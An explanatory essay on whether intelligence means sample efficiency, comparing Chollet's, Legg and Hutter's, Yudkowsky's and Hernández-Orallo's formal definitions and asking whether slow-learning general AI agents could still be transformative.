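# Intelligence as sample efficiency, and whether general AI agents need it to be transformative

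## Generality, intelligence and agency as three separate properties

Writers on artificial intelligence use "intelligence" in at least two ways. Many mean how much a system can do, and how well. Others mean how quickly it learns to do something new. The machine-learning term for that speed is sample efficiency, meaning how little experience (examples, trials or words of text) a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The AI researcher François Chollet built a formal definition of intelligence around this idea, and Dwarkesh Patel starts from it in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on why AI models need so much training data, *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

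An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps, might be able to do most of the jobs that people now do, yet have needed thousands of times more practice than a person to learn each one. It would be intelligent if the word means skill at many tasks, but not if it means learning from little practice. The choice between these definitions is largely verbal. Whether slow learning would limit the agent's economic or military effects is an empirical question, and people who study AI disagree about it.

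### Goel's division

In *An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI* (2025), the introduction to his essay "Counting Down Capabilities", Shashwat Goel (shash42) separates three properties that the debate tends to conflate. He defines generality as usefulness in as many tasks and fields as possible, intelligence as learning new skills from as few experiences as possible, and agency as planning and carrying out a long chain of actions. A system with generality and agency is a general agent, whether or not it learns new skills quickly. If it does, Goel calls it a generally intelligent agent.

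Generality in this sense comes in degrees, and no known system is fully general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that even humans are truly general, and they want AI research to aim for specialised, superhuman performance instead.

Goel avoids the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) because it has too many meanings. He thinks some versions of AGI may already exist and others are too vague to work back from. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, similarly starts from the lack of a clear framework for measuring such progress. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* presents a definition based on ten broad, equally weighted human abilities, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored roughly halfway to AGI. Knowledge is one of the ten, so a model can score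 higher by knowing more, without learning any faster.

Goel puts general agents first and the addition of intelligence later. A general agent, on his list, needs reasoning, information seeking, tool use, the ability to act over horizons as long as a year (with the memory this takes) and cooperation between several agents. He already sees progress on these. He writes that the capabilities that would add intelligence "might take longer". He gives no dates because he thinks progress jumps whenever researchers find out how to make a model learn another capability, and it is hard to predict when they will. His order is a judgement about which problems researchers already partly know how to solve. It leaves open how far a system could go with generality and agency alone.

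These properties can occur separately in existing systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has enormous skill and almost no generality, as a reader notes in the discussion under *Disentangling competence and intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The same reader calls AlphaGo very intelligent, using the word to mean skill rather than sample efficiency. Living neurons in a dish are nearly the opposite case. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compared neuron cultures with three standard learning algorithms at the video game Pong and found the neurons more sample-efficient. The comparison gave the algorithms only as much real time as the neurons had, a severe limit for software that can normally run through games much faster. Even so, the neurons learned quickly, though nobody could put them to practical use. A chatbot that answers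 single questions about any subject has considerable generality but hardly any agency.

### What sample efficiency measures

*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) defines sample efficiency by the amount of data a learning system needs to reach any chosen level of performance. For example, two learners, A and B, might have to sort insurance claims into valid and invalid. If A reaches 90% accuracy after practising on 20 claims and B after 20,000, A is a thousand times more sample-efficient. But once both have reached that level, they are equally skilled, and an examiner who sees only their finished work cannot tell them apart.

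That difference starts to matter again when the task changes. Suppose the insurer rewrites its policies, so that both learners have to start again at their old rates, and 100 claims under the new rules come in each week. A is back at 90% after one working day. B needs almost four years, and by then the insurer has probably rewritten the policies again. Now suppose instead that the rules stay the same and the insurer runs a million copies of B. The 20,000 practice claims come to one for every 50 copies, so B's slowness hardly matters. Much of the dispute about slow learners is about which of these two cases the economy resembles more.

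It also depends on where experience comes from. *Statistical limits and conditional complexity in real-world reinforcement learning*, a survey of methods that learn by trial and reward, notes that simulations can generate unlimited data, while real-world data are costly to collect. If the insurer could have simulated realistic claims under the new rules, B could have caught up overnight.

A figure for sample efficiency means little without a target level of performance. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), people saw images of unfamiliar computer-generated objects, two objects to a task, and learned by trial and error which key went with which object. No image appeared twice. Accuracy was 50% on the first trial, when people could only guess. It rose to 65% after one example, 75% after about four, and 87% on the hundredth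 trial. These people learned very quickly if the target is 75%, but the average learner had not reached 90% when the experiment ended.

Those people also brought a lifetime of seeing to the task. What a learner knows or assumes beforehand goes by the name of priors, and priors do much of the work in fast learning. The survey of statistical limits gives a standard result that makes the point with some precision. For a learner that must work out the value of every action in every situation, the number of trials needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

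(number of situations × number of actions) ÷ (tolerated error)²

with the other quantities in the problem held fixed. Twice as many situations means at least twice as many trials, and halving the tolerated error means four times as many. No clever algorithm gets below this floor in the worst case. A learner does better only where it can rule the worst case out, because it already knows, for instance, that similar situations call for similar actions. Botvinick and colleagues add the obvious catch, which is that a strong assumption speeds learning only if it happens to be right.

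Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* warns that "sample efficiency" is probably a crude label for a mix of different capabilities. The warning is fair because a learner may need few examples to recognise an object but many to drive a car, so any single measure of its overall sample efficiency depends on which tasks are chosen.

### How a model comes by a skill

Language models, the neural networks behind most current AI agents, acquire skills in several ways, all loosely called "learning".

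The first stage is pretraining. Developers have a network predict what comes next in very large amounts of text and other data, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Patel roughly estimates that the amount of text is close to a million times what a person hears and reads while growing up.

Developers then train the model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a calculation with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Patel describes this as manufacturing data, because developers use computing power to find good attempts and then train the model to predict them. If the model has no chance of succeeding,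 there is nothing to reinforce. Patel argues that this is why developers also need large numbers of worked examples from human experts in every field they want to cover. One widely used form of RLVR has the model generate hundreds to thousands of attempts at each problem, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

In-context learning does not change the model's weights. A user puts instructions, examples or a whole manual into the prompt, and the model adapts while that material is in its context. The adaptation is lost when the session ends, unless somebody saves the material and supplies it again. Continual learning would be lasting improvement from experience after deployment, like that an employer expects from a new employee over the first months. *Disentangling competence and intelligence* observes that most AI systems cannot update their weights after training,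 though a language model can compensate a little by writing text that serves as context for its later output.

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) provides a usable rule for deciding what counts as learning a new skill. It reserves "learning" for updates that depend on newly observed experience, and uses "planning" for extra computation that improves predictions or behaviour without new data. By that rule, pretraining and RLVR are both learning. The model gains skills it did not have before, and they are real skills even though they took so much training to acquire.

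In this vocabulary, a model that solves a hard problem after working on it for an hour has planned, even if the problem was unfamiliar. One example, from the discussion of the LessWrong essay, is a hunter-gatherer who wants fruit from a thorny tree, so he breaks a long branch off another tree and knocks the fruit down. Even if he has never faced this problem before, he can solve it by combining what he already knows about branches and loose objects, without revising any belief about how the world works. Solving a new problem is therefore different from acquiring a new skill, and a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other.

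In-context learning is hard to classify because learning something new and recalling something old may look the same from the outside. A model that reads the rules of a newly invented game and then plays it well has used new experience to do something it could not do before. If the prompt only steers the model towards a game that was in its training data, it has learned nothing. Continual learning is a separate issue because it concerns how long an improvement lasts, not how much experience the improvement took. A model retrained every night on a million transcripts would learn continually but very inefficiently. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists continual learning and data efficiency as two problems.

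Measured sample efficiency also depends on whether earlier experience is counted. Botvinick and colleagues argue that fast learning generally depends on earlier slow learning. They describe networks whose weights change over a long series of related tasks, too slowly to solve any one of them, until the network's internal activity becomes a learning procedure that solves each new task quickly. They compare this with an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who showed monkeys many pairs of unfamiliar objects, each for six rounds, with food always under the same object in a pair. Eventually, a monkey needed only one trial with a new pair to know which object to choose. Its sample efficiency was very high on these late pairs but much lower over the whole series, because it had needed many trials to learn that the food stayed under the same object.

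A language model that picks up a task from three examples in its prompt is like Harlow's monkeys late in their series of problems. It learned the task quickly if only the three examples count, but extremely slowly if its pretraining counts too. Both counts are correct, so any claim about a model's efficiency has to state which experience it includes. For an employer who wants to hand over an unfamiliar task, the relevant experience is whatever more the model needs to learn it.

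### Transformative AI as an effect

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for AI that brings about a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which he wrote, later stressed that this is an extreme threshold, well beyond what people usually mean by a "transformative technology" or a fourth industrial revolution.

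Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI is transformative under it if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or earned over half of all wages.
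- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thinks anything that meets the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

Whether an AI system counts as transformative does not depend on how it acquired its abilities. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a less restrictive term than AGI or superintelligence, and he allowed for transformative systems that lack many human abilities and have their impact through a small number of domains. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws the same contrast, noting that older terms such as "human-level AI" imply that concern should centre on systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for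 AI safety research, describes the difference as one between capabilities and effects. Sample efficiency, by contrast, is a property of a learner, whether or not anyone ever puts it to use.

The two definitions are logically independent, so a slow learner could in principle transform the world. Fast learning may still be necessary in practice, and Karnofsky's descriptions leave room for this in two ways. If each job needed its own expensive round of training, and too few customers wanted that job done to pay for it, the system would be too expensive to be transformative. And if the necessary functions of a scientist include learning from a handful of difficult experiments, a slow learner would be unable to perform them all.

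The thesis is that a general agent could bring about a transition on this scale using skills its developers trained into it at great expense, even if it remained poor at learning new ones. This goes further than Goel, who calls generally intelligent agents transformative but doesn't claim here that general agents without intelligence would be. The thesis could hold in some fields but not others. The three fields that matter most correspond roughly to Karnofsky's descriptions.

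How far slow-learning agents could transform paid work depends largely on how much of each job consists of tasks common enough to train for in advance. Patel thinks that this share varies widely between occupations, and that even software engineers regularly face problems far from anything in the training data. Agents might also do great damage using only familiar skills, though these may not be enough against people who notice and change their defences. According to Patel, AI companies plan to handle the jobs that training cannot cover by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. That would make slow learning a temporary limitation, unless the research itself requires fast learning, in which case the plan is circular.

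## Formal definitions that count the cost of learning

Goel defines intelligence as learning new skills from as few experiences as possible. This definition doesn't specify which skills matter, how good the learner has to become, or how to treat a learner that knew half the task before it started. Several researchers have tried to define these things mathematically. They count different resources used in learning, and whether an agent that needed extensive training counts as intelligent depends on which ones.

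### Chollet's case against measuring skill alone

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a known task, however high, cannot show that a machine is intelligent. Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people, because someone who plays chess well must have learned it using a general ability that would have served for many other things too. A machine can play well without that ability. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on a fixed program for searching through moves. Its builders learned how to make a chess machine, but according to Chollet neither the machine nor what they learned was of any use beyond similar board games.

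Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with priors or with data. A programmer who writes a chatbot's reply to every question she can think of is using priors. The intelligence at work is hers, and Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

His example of gaining skill through data is a lookup table that stores situations together with a good action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and repeats its action. This is a crude learning algorithm, and how far it generalises depends entirely on its rule for judging similarity, so more data don't help it with situations far from any it has stored. But if developers can generate unlimited data, as they can for a video game, they can fill the table until it holds an example close to every situation that could arise, and the program will then play as well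 as they like.

The more varied a task is, the more stored examples it takes to cover it. If a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and the examples have to be 0.01 apart, about 100 cover the task. With two such numbers it takes 10,000 examples, and with ten it takes 10²⁰. Chollet thinks coverage this dense is impractical for valuable real-world tasks such as driving.

He also cites OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably.

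In 2019 Chollet judged that the deep learning systems of the time were essentially lookup tables of this kind, though he allowed that later methods might generalise better. The argument about measurement doesn't depend on that judgement, because any system's high score at a task that developers could prepare for might reflect either good learning or a lot of preparation.

Chollet calls task performance a perfectly appropriate measure of success when people only want a system to do the specified task, even if its skill comes from large amounts of training data or built-in knowledge. He is concerned with systems that must handle situations their developers did not plan for.

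### Chollet's formula

Chollet treats intelligence as a property of the system that learns, and skill as a property of the program it produces. When a network is trained to play a video game, the training procedure is the "intelligent system" and the finished network is a "skill program". During training, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and the system uses the feedback to produce a new program. The final program is then tested on new situations without further help from the system, and its skill is its average total score.

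For tasks with a pass mark, his formula is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

where Σ adds up the training histories C that get the system to the pass mark.

The scope is the set of tasks T, each with a value ω that Chollet acknowledges is subjective. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence gives weight only to tasks that matter to people. Chollet thinks every measure of intelligence has to choose a scope, because human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people easily find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when looking for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. The formula takes an average, so a system does not raise its score merely by being able to learn more tasks. The evaluator sets the breadth by choosing the scope, and Chollet wants comparisons only between systems that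 can learn the same tasks.

The threshold θ is the level of skill at which the evaluator counts a task as solved. A second version of the formula instead uses the highest level the system can reach.

A curriculum C is one complete training history, with all its situations, responses and feedback, and p(C) is the probability of that history. The sum includes only successful histories, so a system that reaches the threshold half the time scores half as much as one that always reaches it, other things being equal. Better teaching also raises the score.

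The remaining three terms are generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E). To put them on one scale, Chollet borrows from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros contains very little information because a short loop prints it, whereas a long random string generally has no program much shorter than itself. A relative version measures the shortest program that prints one string when given another as input, without counting the input's length. That program's length is close to zero if the input already contains the string to be printed.

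A hard-coded rule, a hint and a thousand training examples are hard to compare directly, but each shortens the remaining description of a solution, so all three can be measured in bits. The choice of programming language changes description lengths by at most a constant.

Suppose the shortest program that solves a task at the threshold is 1,000 bits long. If someone who has the untrained system needs only 700 more bits to write that program, the system's priors are 0.3. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so adding a botanical encyclopedia to a chess program would barely raise its priors for chess.

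Experience is the relevant new information in the training data. At each step, Chollet calculates how many bits the new data would save in describing the solution, given the system's current state. He adds up these savings and divides the total by the 1,000 bits. Noise adds nothing, and repetition adds only what the learner failed to take in the first time. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a course and a slow one needs 90 more, the fast learner's experience includes ten steps and the slow learner's includes all 100. Experience can therefore exceed 1, unlike priors, which cannot.

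Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the untrained system nor the training situations account for. To find it, take the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training, add the untrained system, and see how many bits are still missing. (Chollet's wording describes this as the share that these two things explain, but his ratio gives the share they leave unexplained, and his discussion requires that too.)

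Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. The point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the one at 0.15 is labelled "true". A very short rule, that positive numbers are true, fits both. But the rule fails on a new point at −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one labels the new point correctly. In Chollet's view, preparing for situations like this means keeping information that past experience gave no reason to keep, and he gives more credit for tasks that demand it.

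Nobody can compute these quantities exactly. Proving that the shortest possible program is 1,000 bits long would require ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever. No general method can distinguish a program that will never finish from one that is slow. Finding a short program therefore gives only an upper limit on the true length. Priors and experience depend on differences between such lengths, so estimates of them based on upper limits could be too high or too low.

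Chollet therefore recommends a simpler procedure in practice, which is to compare systems with similar priors and the same scope, and find which needs the least experience to reach a fixed level of skill that all of them can attain. This measures sample efficiency under controlled conditions. He designed the ARC puzzles as a first attempt at such a test.

### A worked example

This example uses a simplified version of Chollet's score and invented numbers. Two systems, A and B, learn three tasks to the same level of skill. Every task has a value and a threshold of 1, and each system has a single training history that always succeeds, so the score for a task is generalization difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience.

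| Task | System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Card game | B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Filing | A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Filing | B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delivery routes | A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Delivery routes | B | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A averages 0.83 and B 0.13, although they end up equally skilled.

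On the card game and the delivery routes, B starts with the same priors as A but needs to see the same information repeatedly. For filing, B's developers built in nine-tenths of the solution, so B needs less experience than A. That makes B the more sample-efficient learner on that task, but its score is still only a tenth of A's. The built-in knowledge lowers B's score in two ways, by raising its priors and by leaving it less to generalise. Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency is therefore a stricter standard than sample efficiency alone.

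For a language model, as for Harlow's monkeys, the score also depends on where one starts counting. If the system is a training procedure that starts from a blank network, pretraining counts as experience, which has no upper limit for a slow learner. If the system is the finished model learning a new task from its prompt, pretraining counts as priors, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose the blank network has no priors, experience of 50 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5, which gives a simplified score of 0.01. The finished model might have priors of 0.8, experience of 0.1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.1. Its score would then be 0.11, eleven times as high, although it is physically the same machine.

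### Legg and Hutter: reward lost while learning

A well-known older definition has no term for priors or experience. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions of intelligence. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) puts the number at about 70. Legg and Hutter summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then formalized that mathematically.

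In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a player who learns will eventually notice and change the guess.

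The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with the sum running over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same kind of quantity that Chollet uses. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

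Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily to credit agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position in the sequence, also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An intelligent guesser would still choose 10 because it follows from a simpler rule.

The measure strongly favours agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and has little weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below an agent that records which actions have led to reward after each observation, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

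Fast learning improves an agent's score only because a slow learner misses reward while it learns. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up after 640 rounds and is ahead from then on. Which agent did better depends on how much early reward counts relative to late reward. In the final definition, this depends on how each environment distributes its total reward over time.

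The reward lost to slow learning can therefore vary enormously between environments. If an environment gives 0.001 for each right answer over 1,000 rounds, a learner that gets nothing right for ten rounds and everything right afterwards collects 0.99. One that needs 100 rounds collects 0.90, so a tenfold difference in sample efficiency produces a difference of 0.09 in reward. If the environment instead gives nothing for the first 100 rounds and spreads the whole reward over the other 900, both learners collect 1, the same as an agent that knew all the answers beforehand.

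Legg and Hutter's measure does not count anything that happened before the agent met the environment, and they accept this openly. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter respond that if such a machine performed well across a wide range of environments, they would not care how it did so. Chollet would credit the skill to whoever made the table, not to the machine's intelligence. Years of expensive training before the test would not lower an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, so a slow-learning general agent could score well wherever its training had prepared it.

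In practice, nobody can prepare a machine for such an enormous range of environments, so a real agent with a very high score would almost certainly have to be good at learning. Legg and Hutter say that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data, which is true as long as the agent starts without prior knowledge.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computation out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. No computer can run the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by how simple it is and how well it fits what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

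Υ is uncomputable for the same reason as Chollet's terms, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. It also depends on the reference computer used to measure program length, a choice that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different reference computer can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be minor for very capable agents.

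### Yudkowsky: results divided by resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, wanted the definition of intelligence to include resources. In *Optimization* (2008), he first defines the power of an "optimization process", which is anything that steers the world towards outcomes it ranks highly. Its power depends on the fraction of all possible outcomes that it ranks at least as highly as the one it achieved, and a smaller fraction means more power. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good, that is about 20 bits of optimization, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

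Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. His post of 28 October 2008, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, gave the idea its name. According to LessWrong's one-sentence summary of the post, the divisor can be either the resources needed or the amount of prior optimization that went into the system. Prior optimization is close to what Chollet later called priors. A chess program that took a team of experts years to write would get less credit than one that worked the game out for itself.

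Evolution is Yudkowsky's main example of great power with little intelligence. It produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms. Engineers achieve a lot in decades, so he calls evolution stupid by human standards.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. He proposed describing how a system's output changes with each of its inputs, as economists do for a factory. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point in a follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, calling the division "a very naive method".

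Dividing bits of optimization by the amount of computation is a flawed measure of intelligence because it can give identical programs different scores. A program that tries 1,000 options at random and keeps the best will typically end up with something in the top thousandth, which is about 10 bits. With a million tries, it gets about 20 bits. Dividing by the number of tries makes the short search 500 times as intelligent as the long one, although the program is the same. The measure can also give equal scores to minds of different quality. In Yudkowsky's example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their scores are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed, since random search would need about a trillion times as many tries, not twice as many, to go from 40 bits to 80.

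Yudkowsky concludes that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of systems unranked. If two systems use the same resources, the one that gets better results is more intelligent. But if one uses less computing power and the other uses fewer examples, they can't be ranked without deciding how many examples a given amount of computing is worth.

*Optimization* also bears on whether slow learners could be transformative. Yudkowsky considers a powerful optimization process both necessary and sufficient for an AI to help or harm humanity on a global scale, and he dismisses the objection that such a machine would not be "really intelligent". Power here means the total amount of optimization, before dividing by the resources used. By his definitions, then, a wasteful system could have an enormous effect without being especially intelligent, provided that someone could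 pay for the resources.

He has since put more emphasis on learning. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* is a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares. It recommends judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. Humans have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than whales without an instinct for either, because they can learn about domains evolution did not prepare them for.

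The If Anyone Builds It page compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, and Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on her usual trips. Beth has to spend longer planning, but she can drive to places she has never been, and could use the map to avoid traffic or even help lay out another town. Beth's advantage is different from learning quickly, and the page includes neither the hours she spent studying the map nor a formula. According to the page, there is no mature formal theory of generality, and nobody has a satisfactory way to quantify the range of environments and challenges involved.

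### Few samples, unlimited computation

Beth needs no new experience to find an unfamiliar address, but she has to think harder than Alice. Solomonoff induction is an extreme example of this trade-off between experience and thinking. It is a prediction method named after Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory. AIXI extends it from predicting to acting.

In its simplest form, the method predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s that an unknown program is printing. It starts with every possible program, written in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another. A program that is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so the weights sum to at most 1. To predict the next symbol, the method adds up the weights of the programs that predict 0 and of those that predict 1, and picks the symbol with the larger total. Once the actual symbol appears, it removes every program that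 predicted wrongly.

This method can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose the true program is 100 bits long. Its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and it never drops out because it is never wrong. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears, so after m mistakes at most 2⁻ᵐ is left. The true program's 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is always part of what is left, so the method makes at most 100 mistakes, even if the sequence is a trillion symbols long.

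Solomonoff's own version predicts probabilities, and his theorem also covers sequences that are partly random. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, then the expected sum of the squared errors in the predicted probability of a 1, over the infinite sequence, is at most K × (ln 2) ÷ 2, or about 0.35 × K.

Solomonoff induction is close to ideal in its use of data, because no predictor can guarantee much better results in the worst case. For any fixed rule of guessing, there is some sequence whose first 100 symbols all contradict the guesses, and a program not much longer than 100 bits can print those symbols and then repeat a single symbol forever.

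The method uses computation very inefficiently. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, so a computer that tested a billion per second would need roughly 40 trillion years to try all the programs of that length alone. The full method is impossible even in principle, because some programs run forever without printing the next symbol and no general procedure can identify them all.

Chollet's lookup table has the opposite trade-off to Solomonoff induction. Finding the nearest stored example takes little computing, but filling the table may take more examples than anyone could collect. Calling a learner "efficient" is therefore close to meaningless unless we say whether it saves examples or computing.

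Real systems fall in between, and developers can often trade one resource for the other. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does this by having the model attempt the same problem repeatedly. The model may need no more problems than a student does, but it needs far more attempts, and each attempt uses computing power.

The economic question depends heavily on which resource runs short. A company can buy more computing power and repeat a checkable exercise as many times as its budget allows, but it cannot buy a thousand more financial crises to learn from or make a year-long clinical trial finish overnight. Chollet's formula also leaves out computation. He lists it as a possible addition, along with time, energy and the risk involved in gaining experience, but in 2019 he considered efficiency with information the most useful thing for researchers to measure.

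| Definition | Range | Skill | Samples | Computation | Priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | A chosen scope of tasks, averaged | A threshold for each task, or the best level the system can reach | Yes, as relevant new information | No | Yes, as a cost |
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments with limited reward, simple ones weighted more | Expected total reward | Only through reward lost while learning | No | No; useful built-in knowledge raises the score |
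| *Optimization* | Any domain in which outcomes can be ranked | How rare an equally good outcome is, in bits | Only if counted among the resources | Yes, among the resources | Yes, if prior optimization is the divisor |
| If Anyone Builds It | The variety of domains a system can learn | Only as a result of learning | Not specified | Not specified | Knowledge already held does not count as generality |

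## Objections to equating generality with sample efficiency

The claim that being general means learning new things fast goes further than these definitions. *If Anyone Builds It* comes close to making it when it recommends judging generality by how much something learns. If the claim were true, a general agent that learned slowly would be a contradiction, and there would be no need to look at evidence about jobs or weapons.

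The claim that generality is sample efficiency could be a definition of "general" or a prediction that any system able to do a great many things will also learn from few examples. Some objections apply only to the definition, while others also make the prediction doubtful.

### Fast but narrow, slow but broad

Machine learning already has fast, narrow learners and slow, broad ones. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) compared the two. The slow learners were ordinary neural networks trained from scratch on one problem. The fast ones had gone through meta-training, which is long practice on related problems. Botvinick and colleagues likened this practice to that of Harlow's monkeys.

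In one experiment, networks had to learn hidden rules for turning one short list of numbers into another, and each rule combined strong patterns with weak ones. The ordinary networks learned the strong patterns first and the weak ones much later. The meta-trained networks learned almost all the patterns at the same time, much as an ideal statistical method would, but they had learned only how to learn rules of this kind. The method used to train the ordinary networks also works on pictures, board games and text, so the paper calls ordinary learners "domain-general, sample-inefficient" and meta-trained ones "domain-specific, but sample-efficient".

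A defender of equating generality with sample efficiency can reply that the claim was never about learning quickly in a single domain. Chollet's formula averages over a scope of tasks, so a network that learns only number rules quickly would score badly on a wide scope. This answers the objection about narrow, fast learners, but only because the evaluator specifies the breadth separately. It is harder to answer the objection about systems that learn slowly but can do many kinds of tasks. In 2019 a defender could have said that the training method was broad but each finished network was narrow, but that reply is weaker now that a single language model can draft contracts and write software.

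The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, goes further and defines generality without mentioning learning. He compares two agents that each average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, and the other gets four perfect scores and a zero. The first seems more general, but an even spread of scores can't be the definition, because any sensible agent does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. He therefore calls an agent general if it succeeds at every kind of task up to some level of difficulty.

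To calculate this, an evaluator gives each task a difficulty h and finds ψ(h), the share of tasks of that difficulty that the agent solves. Then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

Capability is the area under the agent's success curve. Spread is zero if the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Spread grows as the agent's successes move towards harder tasks while it still fails easier ones.

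Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. Agent A solves every task up to 5 and none above. Agent B solves half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it can do only those involving numbers. Agent C fails everything below 5 and solves everything above. All three have a capability of 5. A has a spread of 0 and therefore infinite generality, B has a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2, and C has a spread of about 7.1 and a generality of 0.14. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later rescaled the measure to run from −1 to 1, which would put A at 1, B at 0 and C at −1.

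He and his colleagues applied the rescaled measure to people, other animals and software. They gave 496 people 23 mazes of varying difficulty and found an average generality of 0.31. The correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03, so the people who could solve harder mazes were no more consistent than the rest. About 13% scored below zero for generality, which means they tended to fail on the easier mazes.

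One study compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that ask for a missing letter in a series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall, but they were less general than most of the people because they missed some simple series built on other patterns. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 odours had low generality, since the number of odours made little difference to whether they chose correctly.

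Capability and generality sometimes rose together. In an object-recognition test of people, macaques and six neural networks, their correlation was 0.92, although the researchers warned that the narrow range of difficulty might have produced it. Measured generality also depends on the difficulty scale. When the researchers tested 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, changing the scale changed which program was the most general.

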